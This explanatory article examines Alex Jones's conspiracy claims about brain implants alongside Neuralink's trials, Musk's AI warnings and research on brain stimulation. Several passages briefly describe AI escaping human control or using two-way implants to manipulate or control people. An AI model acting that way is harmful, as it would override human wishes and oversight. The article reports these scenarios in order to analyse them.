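# Alex Jones on brain implants, Neuralink and Elon Musk's warnings about AI

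## Neuralink and Elon Musk's case for linking people to AI

Alex Jones is an American radio and internet broadcaster from Austin, Texas, who founded the website and broadcasting business Infowars in 1999. Outside his own audience, he is best known for calling the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School a hoax. Courts in Texas and Connecticut awarded victims' families more than a billion dollars in 2022 over those claims. His larger subject is a supposed elite he calls the "globalists", a word that critics say often carries antisemitic meaning. He has long said that this elite plans to control people through technology and to merge with machines, and he fits brain implants into that story. Elon Musk fits into it awkwardly because he warns that AI could be dangerous, but his company Neuralink makes brain implants that he hopes will let people keep up with AI.

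### From electrode to cursor

A brain–computer interface records brain signals and turns them into commands for a computer, sends signals into the brain, or does both. Some of these devices sit outside the head, such as a cap of electrodes on the scalp, while others are implants that a surgeon places in or on the brain. Implants can record the activity of brain cells or stimulate them, which means changing their activity with electric current. Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016, designed the implant in its current trials to record brain activity.

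Musk's biographer Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot then sews threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads are too thin to place by hand. According to Neuralink, 64 threads carry 1,024 electrodes, 16 to a thread, and run to a sealed unit about the size of a quarter in the skull. The user charges the unit's small battery wirelessly.

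Brain cells signal with brief electrical pulses. When a person who cannot move tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it, cells in the motor cortex still fire, and nearby electrodes pick up the voltage. Chips in the implant process the signals and send them by radio to an app on a computer. The app decodes them by matching the pattern of firing across many electrodes to a movement the user probably intends, such as "left and slightly up" or "click", and the cursor moves. The user watches the cursor and corrects it, as with a mouse. The app estimates intended movements many times a second, but it does not read sentences or opinions from the brain.

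### The trials so far

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected Neuralink's first application for human trials in 2022. After the company addressed the regulator's safety concerns, Noland Arbaugh received the first implant on January 28, 2024. An accident in 2016 had left him paralyzed from the neck down. Before the operation, he used a tablet with a mouth-held stick that a caregiver had to put in place. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) describes him playing chess, Civilization VI and Mario Kart by thought, often while lying in bed, and using the device for 69 hours in one week.

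It also reports that in the weeks after surgery a number of the threads slipped out of his brain, and his score on the company's test of cursor control fell from about 8 to about 2. Neuralink's engineers rewrote the software to make better use of the electrodes that still worked, and the score rose back to around 8. For the second participant, Alex, the surgical team reduced the movement of the brain during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reports no slipping threads. Alex moved a cursor within five minutes of connecting, and on his second day he designed a mount for his charger in engineering software.

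The number of participants has grown quickly since. Neuralink reported 21 in January, up from 12 the previous September, according to Santhosh (2026) in *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials*. Seven people have taken part in Britain, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November 2026 the company counted more than 30 participants worldwide, and it announced that the FDA had cleared it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a later-stage study used to support a request to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the implant remains experimental and does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink says it has had no serious adverse events related to the device, so it evidently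 does not count what happened to Arbaugh's threads as one.

These are small studies of very ill or badly injured people. According to Veeva's copy of the US trial register, the PRIME study has an estimated 15 patients, all with severe quadriplegia that has lasted at least a year, and accepts no healthy volunteers.

A separate study, VOICE, tries to restore speech. Veeva lists six participants, all of whom receive the implant, so there is no comparison group. On September 17, 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT published *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова*, in which Darth Sahara (2026) reported the company's first demonstration of imagined speech. The second VOICE participant, who has the paralyzing disease ALS, produced a spoken phrase by thinking it. Four days later, Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into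 Spoken Words*, described a video of the third participant, Terry, doing the same. The audible voice can be a copy of the patient's own from before the illness, according to Myle in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. Myle adds that peer-reviewed data have yet to appear, so it is hard to judge how often the decoder gets words wrong outside these demonstrations.

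Other groups are also developing brain implants, and Neuralink may not be ahead of them. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes University of California, Davis, implants that let a 46-year-old man with ALS speak with a 10-millisecond delay. Reanalysis raised the intelligibility of his words to 94%. A 58-year-old trained singer who had lost her voice to the disease sang a scale.

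Neuralink's planned sight implant, Blindsight, would stimulate the brain, whereas everything described so far records from it. The implant would bypass the eyes and trigger cells in the visual cortex directly, so that completely blind people could see something, at low resolution at first. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an account of the company's January update, reports that the Blindsight trial was still waiting for regulatory approval.

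### Musk's warnings, and his own AI

Musk was warning about AI before Neuralink existed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and that October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization and asked them to regulate it before something went wrong. He repeated the comparison with nuclear weapons at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that November he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity at the British government's AI Safety Summit. By March 2024 he was putting the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 percent. At Davos in January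 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any single person by the end of the year, and that people should be very careful with it if they did not want to live in a *Terminator* film.

Musk was also building AI during these years. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and left its board in 2018. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the pause letter, and it released its chatbot, Grok, the week of the British summit. In August 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him what it takes to win in AI. Musk said a company needs the most powerful computers for training and has to improve them faster than everyone else. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* contains no sign that he saw a tension between that answer and the worries about AI he had discussed a few minutes earlier.

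### The bandwidth argument

Musk also makes his fullest case for joining people to AI in that interview, and it is a better argument than the slogans suggest. He describes the mind as having layers. The limbic system, an old part of the brain, produces wants, and the much more intelligent cortex works mostly to satisfy them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, so Musk considers people cyborgs now. If AI goes well, it joins that third layer and works to give people what they want, with humans as the "source of will".

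For this to work, the AI has to know what people want, and people are very slow at telling it. Musk compares the AI to someone who sincerely wants to make a plant happy when the plant is "not saying a lot". An AI that can communicate at terabits per second would be "talking to a tree" when dealing with a person who manages a few bits per second. The slow link thus weakens the connection between human wishes and what machines do, even if nobody has built a hostile machine, and a faster link would strengthen it, especially if it sped up the person's output. Musk has said elsewhere that people will be "left behind" even in a benign scenario, but that with an interface "we can actually go along for the ride".

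Asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety, Musk said it "may help" but that he would not call it a panacea. He wants to treat patients first, because surgery always carries some risk and a paralyzed person has the most to gain. Once thousands of people have used the implant safely for years, he would offer it to healthy people, and he expects hundreds of millions of users within a couple of decades. In January 2026 he was still describing the goal of implants that go beyond repair to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", in remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*.

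Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In the test, the user must click on the right square in a grid. Each correct click is worth log₂(*N*) bits, where *N* is the number of squares, and wrong clicks count against the total. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 8 bits per second means roughly 49 correct clicks a minute.

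Musk's account of the present data rate is muddled. He told Fridman that Arbaugh, with only 10 to 15 percent of his electrodes working, had reached "a bit per second", twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* found it unclear which record he meant, and cited a 2017 Stanford study of three people with earlier, wired devices, the best of whom reached 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached 8.0, about twice that, so Musk's claim about the record is right and "a bit per second" is probably a speaking or transcription error.

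| Who | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three users of earlier devices, 2017 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Arbaugh, first session, 2024 | 4.6 | Neuralink |
| Arbaugh, best by May 2024 | 8.0 | Neuralink |
| Neuralink engineers using a mouse | about 10 | Neuralink |
| One Neuralink user, January 2026 | above 10 | Tesla North |
| Musk's forecast for "the years to come" | 100, then 1,000 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
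| Musk's "maybe" for about 2029 | 1,000,000 | Lex Fridman Podcast |

The best users are now about as fast as people using a mouse, which is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands. To get from 10 bits per second in January 2026 to a megabit per second by August 2029, the rate would have to double about every eleven weeks. If the January record was close to 10 bits per second, it had risen by about a quarter over the previous twenty months.

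Musk also says that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one. Counting a token as one bit is too low, but his estimate is still roughly right, since 16,000 spoken words a day at a generous ten bits each average under two bits per second. However, that average includes sleep and silence. At ten bits per word, someone talking at 150 words a minute produces 25 bits per second, more than double what the fastest implant users have managed with a cursor. A healthy person could therefore communicate with a computer faster by speaking than by using today's implant.

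By Musk's own numbers, implants could still leave people far slower than AI. He thinks they could raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, perhaps more. An increase of six orders would take a person from 10 bits per second to 10 million. An AI working at a terabit per second would still be 100,000 times faster, and by his comparison the person would still be something of a tree. Musk says only that this would be "better than the current situation". That is fair if the aim is to tell a machine what one wants, since a wish may not take many bits, but it is a much weaker argument if the aim is to keep pace with AI.

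It is also unclear what the extra bits would carry. Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022), in *Elon Musk claims Neuralink's brain implants will 'save' memories like photos*, a *Fortune* review of Musk's promises, noted that scientists do not know how to interpret the brain activity behind complex, conceptual thoughts. The speech results of 2026 narrow that gap for words, but they do not show that thoughts have a faster form that more electrodes could record. Musk partly concedes the point when he tells Fridman that compressing an idea into a few words may be useful because it forces people to find what is essential, and that a faster link would probably make them more verbose.

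### A link that runs both ways

Musk envisions implants that carry signals both to and from the brain. The main objection, from Kahn and colleagues in the same *Fortune* article, is that superintelligent machines could use such implants to control humans just as easily as humans could use them to stay on top. The article also called superintelligence science fiction, a judgment from July 2022 that is now dated, but the objection does not depend on when it was made. It would be strange to give an untrustworthy AI access to the brain, and people have less need of an implant to protect themselves from a trustworthy one.

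Musk has touched on this objection without fully answering it. He told Fridman that there "may be some things to worry about in the future", but that the first several years would be spent repairing neurological damage, which addresses only the timing of the risk. His argument suggests a better reply, because it emphasizes human output, which requires only recording. A device that records but cannot stimulate would give a machine faster information about its user's wishes. That might help the machine persuade or manipulate the user, but it could not use the device to alter brain activity directly. Musk, however, wants Neuralink to stimulate the brain as well. He described it to Fridman as "a generalized input-output device", and said that by triggering the right neurons it could produce a particular scent, make things glow, or "do pretty much anything".

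## What Jones says brain implants are for, and what they can do

Jones's story about the globalists requires a machine like an implant that could "do pretty much anything" to the brain, and he was telling that story years before Neuralink existed. Publicity for his 2007 film *Endgame* described a plan to exterminate 80 percent of humanity while the "elites" used advanced technology to live forever. He usually tells the story in pieces, so the fullest version comes from combining broadcasts, a book and, for some of the connections, what people around him have said.

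### The plan as Jones tells it

Jones's book *The Great Reset* (2022) casts Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, as the chief planner. According to *Alex Jones Wrote a Book and Somehow I Have Forced Myself to Read It*, a hostile but detailed review in Current Affairs, Jones writes of a war to "capture control of the human species" and spends a chapter attacking the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. On May 16, 2023, on Steve Bannon's program *War Room*, Jones grouped the American inventor Ray Kurzweil with them. Kurzweil popularized the "singularity", a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and people merge with machines.

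Jones often says that something not human is behind these people. In undated remarks in The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan*, made when he already supported Trump, he describes "an elite playing God" and then says the power at work is the devil, "an alien force, not of this world". On Joe Rogan's podcast on February 27, 2019, he talked about "interdimensional beings", according to The Brogan Report's *Episode 1255*, an unsigned critique of the show. Nobody can test this part of the story, but the claims about implants don't depend on it.

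Jones says the planners want to control everyone else and avoid dying. On Rogan's show in February 2017 he said the elite were "all about transcendence and living forever". He told Bannon, in an exchange transcribed in Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk “more and more is joining our team”* (2023), that rich and famous people attend closed meetings on life extension a couple of times a year and come away promoting transhumanism. This is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the body and mind. Jones said they are happy to race ahead with AI "because those of us that are wealthy will basically live forever".

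Jones does not reject the technology itself. He told Bannon that the people at these meetings are "not bad people". In the remarks in The Week, he says "we need access to life-extension technologies" and complains about who gets them.

Jones's best-documented claims about how the planners would impose technology on everyone else concern technologies other than implants. He writes in *The Great Reset* that globalists will use any issue, from COVID-19 to climate change, to justify more control. He asks readers to imagine being "instantly penalized for wrong thinking" by AI that follows their movements and analyzes their opinions, and he warns of digital identity systems that let a government freeze a bank account at will. Extended to implants, the argument is that people would first be offered a device as a treatment or a convenience, and would later need it for money, work and travel.

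The film producer Aaron Russo told Jones in a 2007 interview that a member of the Rockefeller family had described the elite's goal as putting a chip in every person, which the people in charge could switch off if that person protested. Nobody has corroborated this private conversation. The chip Russo described was a radio identification tag under the skin, which holds a number that a nearby scanner can read and has no connection to the brain.

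Infowars turned to actual brain implants in 2019, when its video maker Greg Reese covered Neuralink's first public presentation. Reese told viewers that a robot would insert a thousand strands of electrodes, a unit would sit behind the ear, a phone app would control it, and human implants could begin the next year. This was a fair description of the design at the time, except that each chip had about a thousand electrodes on far fewer threads. The date was Musk's own forecast, and it was more than three years too early. Musk also said at the presentation that the implant was "not a mandatory thing", an assurance Jones's audience would be unlikely to believe.

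In Jones's account, merging with AI gives the elite endless life and greater powers, while anyone else who survives gets a machine through which the elite can watch and direct them. In the subtitle of his next book, *The Great Awakening* (2023), Jones promises that the globalists will lose. He also returned to Rogan's show in October 2020 with the comedian Tim Dillon, but the transcript in circulation is machine-made and does not name the speakers, so it is a poor source for Jones's own words.

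### What Schwab, Harari and Kurzweil have said

Jones is right that these men are interested in the subject. In January 2016, Schwab told Swiss television that people would be getting chips within ten years, first in their clothes and then perhaps in their skin or brains. Ten years later, Neuralink's implant was still confined to small trials in people with severe disabilities. Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with AI, and he looks forward to it. In a 2018 interview summarized in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

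Harari is a stranger choice of villain. He warned the Davos meeting in January 2020 that biological knowledge, multiplied by computing power and data, equals the ability to "hack" human beings. In *Homo Deus* he had already worried that the rich would upgrade themselves and leave a "useless class" behind, which is very close to what Jones fears. The reviewer at Current Affairs also dislikes Harari, but for lending respectability to Silicon Valley's worst ideas.

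None of this amounts to a plan to put implants in people against their will. Jones arrives at that plan by rewriting the public statements. When Schwab calls for "more agile forms of governance", Jones wonders whether he means execution by firing squad without trial. He did something similar on Rogan's show in 2019. According to The Brogan Report, he correctly cited a magazine article about roughly 20 pregnancies in which researchers had put human cells into pig or sheep embryos. He then worked it into a story about organ harvesting, leaving out that the researchers wanted to relieve the shortage of transplant organs and had brought none of the animals to term.

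The ordinary political complaint underlying Jones's claims is that the World Economic Forum's proposals would give large corporations more say over matters that elected governments should decide. The Current Affairs reviewer takes this argument from Ivan Wecke of openDemocracy. People can object to the proposals without believing that anyone at Davos wants to put implants in their brains.

### What stimulation does to movement, mood and impulse

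Neuralink's current implant only records, so deep brain stimulation provides better evidence on control. Doctors have used it for decades, and well over 150,000 people have received it, most of them for Parkinson's disease or tremor. A surgeon places a thin wire with a few metal contacts deep in the brain, and a battery unit in the chest sends more than a hundred pulses a second through it. In a good case, a shaking hand goes still within seconds.

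The current can also alter mood, sometimes drastically. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease whose doctors were testing the contacts on her wires. When they switched one on, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. She had no history of depression, and the feeling disappeared within 90 seconds after they switched the contact off.

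Stimulation can affect impulses without the patient noticing. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Frank and colleagues had people with Parkinson's disease learn which symbols on a screen were usually rewarded, then choose between pairs of them. People normally slow down when two options look about equally good. Patients with their stimulators on did not, and tended to make these choices faster. Doctors have also seen patients develop gambling or spending problems after surgery, although Parkinson's drugs can cause the same problems.

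In an older, uglier case, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University reported in 1972 that he had given a young man a button that stimulated a pleasure-related region of the man's brain. The man pressed it up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, so this is about as close as real medicine has come to what Jones describes. The stimulation did produce pleasure, but the claim that it changed the man's orientation rests on one patient and no controls.

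*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget and colleagues, 2009) reports the result that helps Jones most. Surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Current in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the head, gave patients a strong desire to move a limb or to speak. A stronger current convinced them that they had done so, though their muscles had not moved. When the surgeons stimulated a region farther forward, patients moved but firmly denied it. So electricity can give people an urge that feels like their own, and even a false belief, at least a brief one about their own body.

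Researchers are getting better at timing and aiming the current. Scangos and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, spent days mapping one woman's brain to find a signal that tracked her symptoms and a spot where stimulation relieved them. They then implanted a device that detects the signal and automatically responds with a few seconds of current, hundreds of times a day. Her depression lifted. The treatment required a willing patient and a team working on her alone, and the settings that helped her would probably not suit someone else.

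### What controlling beliefs would take

In the mid-20th century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of more than a thousand awake patients. He could make them move, hear music or relive what seemed to be memories, but he wrote in *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) that he had found no place in the cortex where stimulation made a patient believe or decide something. A 2009 study is a partial exception, because stimulation made patients believe they had moved when they hadn't. Nobody has found a spot where stimulation changes a person's vote, religion or opinion of a

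public figure.

There is good reason to doubt that such a spot exists, because a belief such as "this politician is honest" depends on memories, words and feelings held across many brain regions, in a pattern that differs from person to person. To install a belief, a device would have to find the relevant cells in that person's brain, work out what their activity means, and change them without disturbing everything else those cells do. It would also have to maintain the change while the person talked to friends and read the news. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or roughly 84 million for each electrode in Neuralink's implant. A contact on a deep brain stimulator is even less precise, because it affects every cell around it.

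Scientists have planted a false memory in mice. For *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez and colleagues altered the animals so that brain cells active in one box would later respond to light. They then put the mice in a second box and shocked their feet while shining light on those cells. Back in the first box, where they had never been shocked, the mice froze in fear. The experiment shows that planting a memory is possible in principle, but it required genetic modification and an optical fiber in the brain, and the memory amounted to "this place is dangerous".

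Work on people is at an earlier stage. In *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human somatosensory cortex* (2025), Valle and colleagues got people with spinal cord injuries to feel edges and movement on hands that had lost sensation. This advance involved one of the best-mapped parts of the brain. *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists erasing traumatic memories among the things neurotechnology might offer, but no approved implant does this.

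However, an implant could be used to control someone without changing their beliefs. Whoever controlled a stimulator's settings could make its owner miserable or euphoric, or turn off a treatment the owner depended on, and use that power to demand obedience. Such blackmail is a more realistic threat than remote-controlled opinions, although it would reach only people who already have a stimulating implant. Phones already offer a way to influence the opinions of millions of people.

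The benefits Jones describes for the elite look no more plausible. No brain implant extends life except by treating illness, and nobody knows how to move a mind into a machine. Fortune judged in 2022 that the fast two-way link Musk wants was years, if not decades, away. That judgment is still sound, because even the best implant users control a computer only about as fast as people do with a mouse.

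### Mind-control experiments and military money

Jones is right that governments have tried to control minds. The CIA's MKUltra program, which ran from 1953 into the early 1970s, paid for work on drugs, hypnosis and electric shock, and its officers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The agency's director had most of the files destroyed in 1973. Under one CIA project, researchers put electrodes in the brains of six dogs and steered them around an open field by rewarding them with current when they went the right way.

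José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, went further in public. In 1963 he stood in a Spanish bullring and stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to an electrode in its brain. Other scientists suspected that the current had only forced the bull to turn and had not calmed it. Delgado later published a book, *Physical Control of the Mind*, whose subtitle, *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, sounds like a phrase Jones might use.

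This history is good evidence that officials will secretly run such experiments on people who have not consented, but poor evidence that the experiments succeeded. Stephen Kinzer, who wrote a biography of MKUltra's chief, Sidney Gottlieb, concludes that Gottlieb found ways to destroy a mind but no way to replace it with a new one.

The military still provides a large share of the field's funding. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding implants for psychiatric illness in soldiers and veterans in 2014. In 2018 it started a program on interfaces for healthy service members, who might use them to direct drones. This supports Jones's suspicion that the military wants more than medicine. But DARPA asked for devices that need no surgery, because it did not expect healthy soldiers to accept an operation. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a plan to put implants in everyone.

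### Privacy, hacking and pressure

The worry about private thoughts has become much more concrete since Jones's books came out. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had severe paralysis and electrodes in the motor cortex. They decoded sentences the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the researchers could pick up some of the numbers, though they had not asked for inner speech. They also built a lock that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password phrase, which the system recognized more than 98 percent of the time. Inner speech is only one part of thinking, and decoding it took a surgical implant and training with a cooperative user, but a recording implant can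 pick up words a person did not mean to send.

Hacking is a risk for any implant with a radio. *Brainjacking* (2016), by Pycroft and colleagues, describes how an attacker could drain a deep brain stimulator's battery, cause the patient pain, or alter their mood and impulse control. No case of a criminal doing this to a patient is publicly known. Since 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for internet-capable medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws.

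Legislators have moved faster on the data, and several measures took effect in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1223 | In force January 2025 | Makes neural data "sensitive" under the state's consumer privacy law, so people can limit its use |
| European Union's AI Act | Bans in force February 2025 | Bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people beneath their awareness; the preamble mentions machine–brain interfaces |
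| Montana's SB 163 | In force October 2025 | Adds neural data to the state's genetic privacy law, with consent rules |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | Adopted November 2025 | Asks governments to protect neural data, and advises against non-medical use in children and productivity monitoring at work |
| Connecticut's SB 1295 | In force July 2026 | Adds neural data to the "sensitive" data that companies need consent to process |

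The rules are patchy. UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, and the American measures are state laws that mostly concern consumer products. Separate medical privacy rules cover hospitals. In September 2025 three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study what national rules should look like.

Pressure to accept an implant is harder to legislate against, because it doesn't have to come from a government. If implants one day made healthy people better at their jobs, workers without one could fall behind even if no employer required it. Musk adds some of this pressure when he talks of people being "left behind" by AI. Wisconsin banned forced microchip implants in 2006 and other states followed, but lawmakers were thinking of identification tags, and a ban on force does little about competition. *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device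 in Your Skull*, in Current Affairs, accuses Musk of sidestepping regulation and using ordinary people as test subjects in his effort to transcend the human form. However, the FDA turned Neuralink down in 2022, and everyone in the company's trials so far has volunteered.

In the best-known case of coercion over a brain implant, surgeons removed the device against the patient's wishes. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that recorded her brain activity and warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that she and the device were one. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook tell her story in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she offered to buy the implant and tried to remortgage her house to pay for it.

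## How Jones took up Musk's AI warnings before December 2023

In May 2023, Jones told viewers that Musk was coming over to his side. Yet by the logic of Jones's story, Musk ought to be one of the chief villains, because he owns the best-known company making brain implants and says openly that he wants people to merge with AI.

The evidence for how Jones took up Musk's AI warnings is thin, consisting of two statements of his own, from November 2022 and May 2023, and two Infowars items, from 2019 and April 2022. Jones is on the air for hours most weekdays and has probably said much more about Musk. But both of his statements are friendly to Musk, so no known statement by Jones supports the idea that he was suspicious of Musk at first.

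### Before Musk bought Twitter

Jones had at least four good occasions to comment on Musk and brain implants: Neuralink's public debut in March 2017, Musk's talk with Joe Rogan in September 2018, and Neuralink's presentations in July 2019 and August 2020. No comment by Jones on any of them has been found.

On his show of September 6, 2017, two months after Musk asked US governors to regulate AI, Jones described AI as an enemy in its own right. He said "the computer is already warring humans against each other" by stirring up arguments over race and culture and bringing in "Islamicists". The right-wing activist Mike Cernovich predicted tiny "quantum A.I. bots" that could enter a person's brain unnoticed, and compared the effect to infection with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that makes mice less afraid of cats. Jones answered that troops had been getting something similar for about 20 years,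 an "anti-stress vaccine" that he said was really a virus that eats parts of the brain.

Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots* (2017) reports the exchange, which it took from Right Wing Watch, a group that monitors the American right. There is no evidence that such a vaccine exists. The story may have grown out of work by the Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky, who used modified herpes viruses to carry protective genes into rats' brain cells. The passages Salon quotes don't mention Musk, but Jones was describing something close to what Musk feared, a machine acting on its own against humanity.

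A year later Musk repeated his warning in an interview with Rogan, which The Singju Post dates to September 7, 2018. According to Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors*, he said that AI would be "outside of human control" and that he had already raised his worries with leading politicians. He called those efforts futile and said that merging with AI was probably the best option left. Twitter permanently banned Jones and Infowars that week.

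The 2019 item from Infowars is Greg Reese's video on Neuralink's first presentation. In the text that is known, Reese describes the device and does not accuse Musk of anything. Others on the right had mixed feelings about the event. TheBlaze, founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, headlined its report *'Terrifying and exhilarating'* (2019) and suggested that the announcement was "perhaps the biggest thing in all of human history".

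At Neuralink's August 2020 presentation, Musk said people might eventually save and replay their memories, and perhaps download them into a new body or a robot. This gave Jones much better material than before, because he accuses the elite of wanting to escape death in exactly this way. Jones went on Rogan's show two months later, but the transcript doesn't label the speakers, so it is hard to tell whether he brought up Musk's remarks.

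### "Don't blame Musk"

Infowars was among the banned Twitter accounts that welcomed Musk's agreement to buy the site in April 2022. *Banned Twitter users celebrate Elon Musk's takeover of the website* (Horowitz, 2022) lists it alongside the white nationalist Nick Fuentes and several promoters of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Horowitz was writing for Media Matters, a liberal group that tracks conservative media and has criticized Jones for years. Everyone on the list had an obvious motive to welcome the deal, since they expected a new owner to let them back in.

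On November 18, 2022, three weeks after completing his purchase of Twitter, Musk ruled out reinstating Jones. He later cited the death of his own first child as a reason. Jones responded the same day in a video on Rumble, a video site popular with the American right. The video is his earliest known statement about Musk. According to CTV News' *Twitter won't restore Alex Jones' account, Elon Musk says*, Jones said he didn't care whether he returned and listed the other places where people could still find him. "Don't blame Musk," he told his followers. He said he was the person "most threatening to the new world order", so nobody should expect Musk to bring him back "on day one".

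Jones took the rejection generously. Some of his supporters were accusing Musk of applying his free-speech principles inconsistently, but Jones made an excuse for him. The excuse also flattered Jones, because it treated Musk's refusal as proof of Jones's importance. The phrase "day one" left open the possibility that Musk would change his mind.

Jones cared more about Twitter than he admitted. On December 1 the rapper Ye, formerly Kanye West, came on his show and let Jones, Fuentes and the activist Ali Alexander use his account, which had more than 32 million followers. After sending his first post, Jones said, "Bam! I'm back on Twitter" (Horowitz, 2022).

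### "Joining our team"

Jones's warmest known remark about Musk from this period came on May 16, 2023, on Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, said that new evidence for Jones's theory seemed to appear every day, and asked Jones what he made of it. Jones described Musk as someone "who more and more is joining our team" and said Musk could see the bleak future the globalists had in mind. He quoted Musk as saying, "Beware of those that worship AI Gods." He placed Harari, Kurzweil and Schwab on the opposing side, then turned to the closed life-extension meetings.

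Media Matters, which is hostile to Jones, published the clip with a transcript. His words are on video, so they aren't in doubt, but Media Matters staff chose where the clip starts and stops, and it ends while Jones is still talking. He may have gone on to mention Neuralink.

The line about "AI Gods" has no known source. Jones may have been half-remembering an interview from the month before, in which Musk told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to build a "digital god". If so, Jones turned a complaint about one man into a warning about a group of worshippers, which fits his story better.

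Musk's politics probably did more than his views on AI to win Jones over. In January 2023 Musk wrote that the World Economic Forum was becoming an "unelected world government". In February he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that people should worry about too much of a single world government. The day before Jones went on *War Room*, Musk compared the financier George Soros, a favorite target of Infowars, to the comic-book villain Magneto, then said that Soros "hates humanity". Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, but as far as anyone can show, Jones didn't praise him until he began attacking the same people Jones did.

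Nine days after the *War Room* appearance, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved its first human trial. Jones's reaction is unknown too. Knowledge Fight (2023), a podcast whose hosts critique Jones's shows, published 15 episode summaries between October 13 and November 29 of that year. None mentions Musk, though one mentions parody songs about Schwab. The summaries are a sentence or two long and some concern old broadcasts, so they are weak evidence that Jones had lost interest in Musk.

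### Two different dangers

Musk mainly fears an AI that people fail to control. In his 2018 interview with Axios, he compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small corners of the world, some of them in zoos. People were more intelligent and wanted the land for other things, so they displaced these animals without plotting against them. Musk argued that a more intelligent machine could treat people the same way without anyone having intended it.

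Jones usually describes people who intend the harm. In his account, globalists want technology that watches and directs everyone else, so they need to control it. An AI that its makers couldn't control would ruin their plan along with everything else. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore supports Musk's warning but, if anything, suggests that the plot Jones describes would be harder to carry out.

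Neither man keeps to his own version. In 2017 Jones described the computer itself setting people against one another. Musk told Axios that Neuralink should bring about a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it, which is close to Jones's complaint about who gets the technology. On October 31, 2023, Musk told Rogan that AI could go wrong if "extinctionists", people who think the planet would be better off without humans, programmed it. The idea of a group that hates humanity building its hatred into a machine could have come from one of Jones's broadcasts. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that Musk was at the AI Safety Summit in England on November 1.

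Even so, Musk does not allege a secret plan, while Jones's whole account of Davos depends on one. In December 2022 Musk wrote that he had turned down an invitation to Davos because it sounded boring, not because he suspected the people there of "diabolical scheming".

Musk and Jones disagree most about what to do. Musk has asked governments to regulate AI, but Jones says the planners use any available issue to justify more control, so he would also have reason to fear a powerful new regulator. Musk also proposes merging with AI, which Jones describes as the elite's goal. Jones has not set out a remedy for AI itself, but his story implies that people should expose the planners and take away their power. This would not address Musk's concern, because an AI built by honest people could still get out of control.

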